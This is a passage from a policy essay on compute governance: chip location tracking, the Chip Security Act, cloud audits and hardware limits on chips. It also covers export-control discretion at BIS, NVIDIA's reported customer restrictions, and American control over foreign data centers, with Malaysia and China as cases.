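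The software collects more than a location check needs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) lists power use, temperature, hardware condition, system configuration and network delay as data it collects. Power readings can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, so customers have reason to care who sees them.

Reports conflict on whether NVIDIA's chip-tracking software sends data directly to the company. CafeF says the measurements go to NVIDIA's verification server. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, says NVIDIA doesn't get data directly and the software can't identify smuggled chips on its own. A smuggler is unlikely to install it, so auditors would still have to look for chips that should be reporting but aren't.

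The Chip Security Act would legally require checks like these. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that it changed little before leaders cleared it for the final bill, which has not yet passed.

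The text that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* shows how the act would work. Within a year of passage, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips sent abroad. It could choose among:

- regular inspections or inventories on site
- statements from an American company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips
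- pings
- other methods that give "significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a forbidden destination.

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different countries and companies. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which would give inspectors a list they don't have today. The act wouldn't apply to chips in the United States.

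NVIDIA was apparently more confident about chip tracking in private than its trade association had been in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But the company's decision to require its own tracking software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers.

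Privacy is a more lasting objection. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that some policy experts thought location tracking would worry customers and might lead to more intrusive controls inside chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

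Huizenga's text says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to a chip, but it leaves in place any power Commerce may have under other laws. It also directs Commerce to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and lets it require them later. It is therefore reasonable for critics to worry about later requirements, even though a ping by itself discloses very little.

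### From the chip to the customer

A B200 in Johor will answer a ping in the same way whether it is working for a Malaysian bank or for ByteDance.

Published models can also provide some evidence of which chips their developers used. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. The researcher Will Depue found that traces of this arrangement can survive training, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. His method identified the chip type correctly for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It also found traces of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

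This check needs no access to a data center and reveals nothing about other customers. But it works only on published weights, and it identifies the kind of chip that generated the starting numbers, which may differ from the kind used for training. It also can't distinguish a smuggled chip in Shanghai from a rented one in Malaysia, so an inspector needs the cloud provider's records for that.

### Auditing what a cloud provider supplied

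In a compute-provisioning audit, the inspector uses the provider's records to work out how much computing each customer received:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a Malaysian provider reports that a Chinese customer used 700 H100s continuously for 90 days, at 16 bits and 40% utilization. The total is:

989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million × 700 ≈ 2.15 × 10^24 FLOP

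The auditor then compares the reported use with the bills. If the report is right, the customer used:

700 chips × 2,160 hours = 1,512,000 chip-hours

But suppose the provider billed the customer for 1,728,000 chip-hours. Over 2,160 hours, that is an average of 800 chips. The reported 700 chips have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, which is below the November rule's threshold of 12 million (about 758 H100s), while 800 chips have about 12.7 million, which is above it.

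There may be an innocent explanation, such as a billing error or a charge for a canceled reservation. The auditor would check the records of which chips the provider assigned to the customer each day. If the customer had reserved 100 extra chips and left them idle, the provider might still have needed a license, because the rule concerns the computing power a data center makes available.

The FLOP total is less certain than the number of chips because many providers can't measure utilization directly. They would have to assume a typical figure or estimate it from power use. The customer's 700 chips performed 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if utilization was 30%, and 2.7 × 10^24 if it was 50%. That uncertainty is much larger than the discrepancy in the bills. It would matter a lot for a rule about the size of training runs, but it doesn't affect the November rule, which counts capacity.

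Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers submit such reports twice a year, perhaps only for customers above a certain size in high-risk countries. Providers already keep most of the records for billing, so the reports should be fairly cheap. They would show how large a customer's projects were and when they took place, but not its data or code. A competitor could still learn a lot from them. For example, a sudden jump from 700 chips to 7,000 might reveal that a company had started training a new flagship model.

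The customer listed in the records may also not be the one using the chips. A reseller can rent the chips and pass them on to someone the provider doesn't know, so the audit has to be combined with know-your-customer checks. Comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business may help. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should be asked why it needs them. However, a front company can claim to be in a business that needs that many.

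To catch customers who split their work among providers, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. That would make the audits more effective but also spread commercially sensitive information among companies that compete with each other and sometimes with their customers.

### Recognizing the type of work

An auditor who knows how much compute a customer used may still need to know what it was for. Training an AI model runs many chips together for long periods and moves large amounts of data between them, which leaves a pattern in power use, network traffic and memory activity. A classifier can learn to recognize this pattern without reading the customer's code. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

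Even a classifier that accurate would raise mostly false alarms if few jobs were AI training. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs, but it would also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The classifier could reduce the number of jobs an auditor has to examine from 10,000 to 590, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for cutting off a customer.

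The tests also took place in cooperative conditions. Ansari found no systematic test against customers trying to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when customers split training among providers. The 95% figure doesn't show whether a classifier can tell different kinds of AI training apart. The November rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so an inspector might have to distinguish training a video recommender from training a language model.

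Providers could introduce classification quickly, because they already collect much of the data it needs. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a provider would be examining the work of every customer, including hospitals and law firms, to find a few that might be breaking a rule. Limiting the checks to customers with hundreds of chips would exempt most customers.

Power readings alone are less intrusive, but they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training gives false alarms.

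### Limits built into the hardware

A chip could count its own operations, so nobody would have to estimate utilization. The H100 already has counters for this, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and an uncooperative owner could interfere with them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each across every chip. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects protecting the circuits against tampering would take more space.

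A meter can also limit a chip's use if the chip stops at a fixed total of computation or needs a license to keep running. In one design, a chip whose license has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed, so a data center with 30,000 H100s would have the computing power of 300. Another design would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. This restriction may become less useful as developers learn to train models with less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether such methods can produce models that keep up with the most advanced ones.

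Chips could also help a developer prove facts about a training run without showing anyone its code. The H100 has a protected area that can confirm which program the chip ran. But when Ansari reviewed the technology in April 2026, this protection didn't yet work across many chips, so it couldn't be used to verify a large training run. Another way to check a training run is to rerun parts of it, which the developer would have to prepare for by saving copies of the model along the way, but this method isn't yet both secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

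How much privacy customers lose depends on the design. A meter that reports one number a month discloses less than a cloud provider's bills, while a system that checks training data or safety tests has to record much more. Customers would also have to trust that the chip reported only what its maker said it did. NVIDIA rejects secret access of any kind, but Chinese officials' suspicions of the H20 suggest that such assurances may not be enough. Software experts say that location checks need not weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. An off-switch is harder to defend on security grounds, since it is meant to let someone other than the owner stop the chip.

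Ansari cites an estimate that these controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that timeline, if chipmakers started in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold before then would mostly remain outside the system.

Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to make tampering cost companies more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. Tampering with the design or at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip produced.

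Foster plans to propose a first version of such a system next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that his bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor and require each chip to verify its license before connecting. The Chip Security Act would at most let officials know that a chip had reached Shanghai, while Foster's plan might let them stop it from working there. That ability would also give whoever issues the licenses power over chips that nobody had smuggled.

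## Who gains control as the rules widen

Foster's proposed operating licenses would let officials in Washington decide whether a chip in Shanghai runs. No rule in force goes that far, but every rule since 2022 has given someone new control over other people's computing. Those who gain the most are the officials who issue licenses, the companies that sell and rent chips, the auditors of AI developers, and the United States in its dealings with countries that host its chips.

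### Officials who decide case by case

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most American agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them. It also lets a company harmed by the final rule ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from nearly all of these provisions, except in some penalty cases. The president must explain changes to the EAR in advance to one committee in each house of Congress, but neither committee has to agree.

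Courts can generally still hear claims that an agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, claimed in June that an agency had exceeded its powers. But if a company's only complaint is that BIS judged its case badly, it can take that complaint to almost no one except BIS.

Congress wrote the first version of this exemption in 1949, when it expected export controls to be temporary. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended repealing it. The conference found that the Commerce Department had little incentive to explain its decisions. The department's written reasons for refusing licenses were often uninformative, and exporters struggled to predict the outcome of their next application. The conference also thought the exemption was unnecessary because the Administrative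 Procedure Act already makes allowances for military and foreign affairs. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote export law in 2018.

US officials can greatly expand or restrict a country's access to advanced chips, as the cases of the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia show. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for advanced chips going to the Emirates but not for those going to Malaysia. By November 2026 their positions had roughly reversed. A July rule (BIS, 2026) moved the Emirates into a more trusted group of countries. At the same time, the Commerce Department approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). The department cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and commitment to preventing diversion. It also said the Emirates had reaffirmed a promise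 to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. That promise has little to do with where chips end up, and few countries can afford to make one like it.

Officials can also withdraw a control as fast as they impose it. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, and said it was closing "a significant loophole". Officials had justified the change on security grounds, but then used it in trade bargaining with China. About six weeks after the change, following a trade truce, the government suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

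BIS can also leave companies unsure which rules apply. It took a year to confirm that its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule didn't cover sales to Chinese-owned buyers abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The November 2026 rental rule adds to this discretion. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also use is-informed letters under the new rule. The Commerce Secretary can extend the five-country license requirement to another country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so the State Department may not be consulted. The terms of the exemptions can also change. To qualify for some of them, companies must file reports, and BIS posts the instructions on a web page with a notice that they "may change".

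Hoefer worries that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that enough precedents can work like a rule nobody proposed. CAISI already tests advanced models, but no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions. Hoefer also points out that it is easier for officials to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that the ability is new to the world, which may push them toward broader controls.

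The argument for discretion is that officials sometimes need to act quickly and secretly. A shipment can leave port within a day, and publishing the evidence against a buyer might expose an intelligence source. Chip designers can also build products that fall just below a published limit, as Nvidia did with the A800. Bargaining may also get better security promises from the Emirates than a uniform rule would.

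These are good reasons to let BIS act first, but they don't explain why a company should get no hearing afterward. The Administrative Conference accepted that Commerce might have to suspend a license without warning, but recommended a prompt formal hearing when the reason was specific to one exporter.

### Companies that screen customers for the state

The screening that the November rule requires of chip sellers also gives them information. NVIDIA has invested in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and through this screening it may be learning about the customers of those companies' competitors.

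Penalties encourage sellers to go further than the law requires, because a seller that turns away a lawful customer loses the sale but pays no fine. The fine for unlicensed shipments can reach twice their value. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed in February 2026 to pay that maximum, about $252 million for shipments worth $126 million. The German company Bosch reported its own violations and cooperated, and its penalty still came to half the value of the goods.

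NVIDIA has reportedly imposed restrictions that go well beyond what the law requires. The Financial Times reported that since summer 2026 the company has required cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* adds that sales representatives and regional managers delivered the requirement verbally, and that it applies worldwide but only to future contracts. NVIDIA also more than halved the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips this year.

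Suppose a provider in Singapore earns $60 million a year from Chinese customers and $40 million from everyone else. To comply, it would have to cut its Chinese revenue to about $38.4 million or earn roughly $22.4 million more from other customers. One Singapore provider said it had become difficult to find enough international customers outside America and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

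NVIDIA's requirement doesn't match the legal one. A provider with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer would pass NVIDIA's test easily if each chip brings in about the same revenue. But those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so under the November rule the provider needs a license. The 51% figure is closer to the majority test that BIS now reads into its 2023 rule.

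According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the report. NVIDIA said US policy encourages every cloud to build on American chips and "win business everywhere they can". If the report is right, the company with most of the AI chip market has made a worldwide rule that its customers can't read, comment on or appeal.

There is still a case for relying on sellers, because a seller that sees every order is better placed than a customs officer to notice when a provider lies. Some providers will lie because the potential profit is so large. TechRadar reports that a rack of NVIDIA's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally, while one sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Sellers' power would be easier to accept if they had to put their conditions in writing and let a provider respond before cutting it off. BIS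 could also publish a list of checks it considers sufficient, which would give sellers less reason to invent their own limits.

Cloud companies could do much of their screening without looking at customers' data or code. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider counts each customer's chip-hours and gets a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold.

### A market with three large landlords

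A few companies would do most of the screening. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The three together had 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter.

Their combined share is falling only slowly. It was 63% in the first quarter, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). Most of the change has been among the three. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Amazon lost three percentage points over the past year and Google gained three. The next largest providers it lists are Alibaba and Oracle with 4% each, SpaceX/xAI with 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2% each.

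These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, and AI services make up about a third of it. Specialist AI clouds had 5% of the whole market in the first quarter but a much larger share of the AI part, so the three leaders' share of AI computing may be below 61%. However, six of the eight companies named above develop AI models themselves, so an AI start-up that answers their screening questions will often be giving information to a competitor.

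The November rule's exemption for American companies also gives them an advantage in the five newly restricted countries, where local competitors must wait for a decision in Washington before they can expand. The rule has been in force for only two weeks, so it is too early to tell from market shares whether this advantage matters. If it does, the rule will have strengthened some of the companies that already dominate the market.

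### Auditors and the companies that hire them

The White House accord and the Illinois law will create a business in certifying AI developers. An auditor gets access to a company's secrets, and could block releases if a law required its approval for them. In return, the company gets a certificate that regulators, customers and perhaps courts may accept as proof of good conduct. As long as the developer pays the auditor and can replace it, the developer probably benefits more.

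There is almost no evidence from AI audits yet, but the January 2026 rule on H200 sales offers a small comparison. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the rule requires the testing laboratories to be American and financially independent, and bars any controlled by a company from China or another embargoed country. A laboratory could meet all these conditions and still fear losing its largest client.

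That fear does limited harm when testing a chip's speed, because a second laboratory can repeat the test. But whether a model's safeguards are good enough is partly a matter of judgment, and two honest auditors may disagree. If one firm audited four of the accord's six signatories, its methods would become the industry's standard even though no legislature or regulator had adopted them.

Governments can also initiate audits. In its settlement with BIS, Applied Materials agreed to several audits of its export compliance and to yearly certifications to the agency. An auditor in that position knows that a regulator expects the results.

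The defense of private audits is that the alternative for now is to take companies at their word, and that an auditor under the accord can't block anything on its own. Financial auditing already has some safeguards, such as the American law that makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step aside after five years. Congress could apply the same rule to AI audits and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer.

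### American reach into other countries' data centers

International law lets a government regulate what happens on its own soil (the territorial principle) and what its companies do abroad (the nationality principle). An Amazon data center in Frankfurt is therefore subject to German law and, to some extent, to American law. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it.

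Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far the nationality principle reaches. They used an AI search tool to look for data center projects in 193 countries, searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry manually. By late 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. For each project they looked for the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided its cloud services. Few projects publish their chip counts, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

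| Operator | Projects | Investment | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but nearly half of the investment, because they run the big ones. To estimate America's worldwide reach, Richardson and colleagues added the 54% of capacity that another study places inside the United States to the American-run share of the rest:

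0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

For AI data centers the same sum gives 80%.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The 54% comes from a count of very large data centers, not of all computing. China publishes little about its sites, so the true American share may be lower. But the calculation treats every unidentified operator as non-American. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of investment. If that held for the unidentified part too, the total would be about 88%.

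A legal claim also does not guarantee control. The United States could order Microsoft to cut off a customer in Germany, and Germany could forbid Microsoft to obey. Richardson and colleagues say the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. They expect the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it did over access to data.

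The remaining 24% of capacity is also subject to American influence. Every AI project whose chips could be identified used American-designed GPUs, so American export law applies even where the operator is local.

For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins took a census of the regions where the largest cloud companies offer computing and recorded which AI chips were available in each. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to developing models, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI chips. A government in the North can therefore set conditions on training runs within its borders, while one in the South can mainly influence how people use models that others have trained.

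That division is a good guide to who can write rules, but it assumes that a country controls the computers on its soil. Richardson and colleagues show why this may overstate a country's control. A country can join the Compute North because an American company built a data center there, but the US government can also have a claim on those machines. The census also leaves out private clusters and national supercomputers, over which some governments have firmer control.

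The best argument for American reach is that it covers chips that have already shipped. If someone starts a dangerous training run in a country with no AI rules, an American operator can stop it, while an export license can only affect future shipments. Host countries also benefit. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA.

### Malaysia, sovereign computing and China

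Malaysia has mostly accepted American authority. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters in November, according to Malaysiakini.

The government lacks information. On December 1 Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that customs officials need the names to check whether anyone later ships the chips elsewhere.

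Malaysia's planned disclosure law should help, since companies would also have to name each new data center's operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But The Straits Times reports that companies will have to declare only GPUs that are under US export controls. BIS could then change what Malaysian law requires by changing its own list.

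Obeying local law may not protect a company either. On November 12, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, because he couldn't see which law it would have broken by using GPUs in its own data centers. Malaysia opened inquiries within a week, and on November 23 the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

Other governments hope to escape this position by building at home. India's data center policy and the EU's AI Continent Action Plan both tie domestic data centers to sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues warn that a local data center doesn't provide sovereignty if a foreign company operates it. About 12% of the projects they found had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, with 30% in Malaysia and 25% in France. They suggest that some countries might do better to spend the money on AI applications and worker training, or to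 negotiate terms with foreign operators.

A country that uses a domestic operator escapes Washington's claim under the nationality principle but is still subject to American export law. To escape export law as well, it needs chips made without American technology, and so far only China is attempting this on a large scale. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips (The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025)). Some projects had to remove foreign chips already installed, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. According to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, Chinese data center projects had drawn $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

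China is also copying the American method. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft is narrower than Lutnick's June order because it covers running a restricted Chinese model abroad but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. If the draft becomes final, a data center in Johor could need Washington's permission for its chips and Beijing's for a Chinese model it runs on them.

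### Would a few companies hold the power anyway?

Supporters of compute governance can reply that a few companies already control the market. NVIDIA chooses who gets scarce chips, three companies control most rented computing, and about five laboratories decide when the most capable models come out. These companies are unelected, so on this view a licensing official who answers to a president and Congress is an improvement.

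The reply is strongest for disclosure laws and audits. California's law requires developers to explain their practices but gives the state no power to stop a model, so it takes some control from the companies while giving the government little more. A public audit report would have the same effect.

This argument is weaker for chip and rental controls, because they don't take power from NVIDIA or the cloud companies. They make those companies the state's inspectors, and NVIDIA's reported 51% requirement suggests that a seller under official pressure will use its market power more. Also, a developer that Amazon turns away can try Google or CoreWeave, but one that BIS turns away can't legally get the same chips from anyone. Competitors can slowly weaken a company's position, as Amazon's loss of three points in a year shows, whereas a legal power usually lasts until a legislature or court removes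 it.

Removing the rules wouldn't disperse this power, but widening them doesn't disperse it either. Much depends on what limits come with each new rule.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in statute | Congress would define what officials may control and why | A new law may widen their powers instead |
| Court approval | A judge would check the evidence before an order took effect | The judge may hear only the government's side |
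| Published criteria | Companies and countries could predict decisions | Designers and smugglers could plan around them |
| Expiry dates | Officials would have to justify each control again | Renewal can become routine |
| Appeals | A refused applicant would get reasons and a second decision | Chips may be out of date before the appeal ends |
| Public compute | Researchers and small companies would depend less on private clouds | Officials would choose the users, and the chips would come from the same suppliers |

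Congress is closest to acting on the statutory limits, but its aim is not to narrow the controls. The "serious risk" test in the Remote Access Security Act would limit them only loosely. Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, took the January 2026 House vote as a sign that American controls were "no longer limited by geography". A clear statute would at least settle arguments that now depend on how BIS interprets its own old rules.

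Expiry dates have a poor record in this field. The export control law of 1979 expired in September 1990, but the president kept the controls in force under emergency powers. Congress had passed a bill to renew the law and add limited court review of licensing, but it failed because he did not sign it. An expiry date does little if the official it is meant to restrain can renew the control alone. It would be more effective if the control lapsed unless Congress voted to keep it.

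The Administrative Conference's old recommendations are still the most complete plan for appeals. Under them, Commerce would give useful written reasons for each refusal, let applicants appeal to the Secretary, and publish decisions that might guide others. A single federal appeals court would review the department's actions so its judges could build expertise. If a refusal relied on classified evidence, the Secretary would personally certify that the evidence supported it, and the applicant's lawyer might see the material under a court-style protective order.

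These steps would slow the government only a little, because BIS could still act first. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would protect companies better, but it makes sense mainly for drastic orders, such as shutting down a model, because BIS handles too many ordinary licenses for a court to approve each one.

Appeals and court approval wouldn't help a provider in Singapore that NVIDIA drops, because a private seller can mostly choose its customers. They also wouldn't do much for Malaysia, whose complaint is about policy rather than a single license. Malaysia's best protection is probably an agreement that sets out what it must do to leave the list of high-risk countries. The November rule's review criteria don't specify how much enforcement and cooperation would be enough.

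Public compute works differently because it gives people another source of computing power. A rich country could offer its universities and start-ups $140 million of computing every year, enough for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. A poorer country might afford a tenth of that. In either case, someone would have to decide who gets access, and a government could keep putting its critics last.
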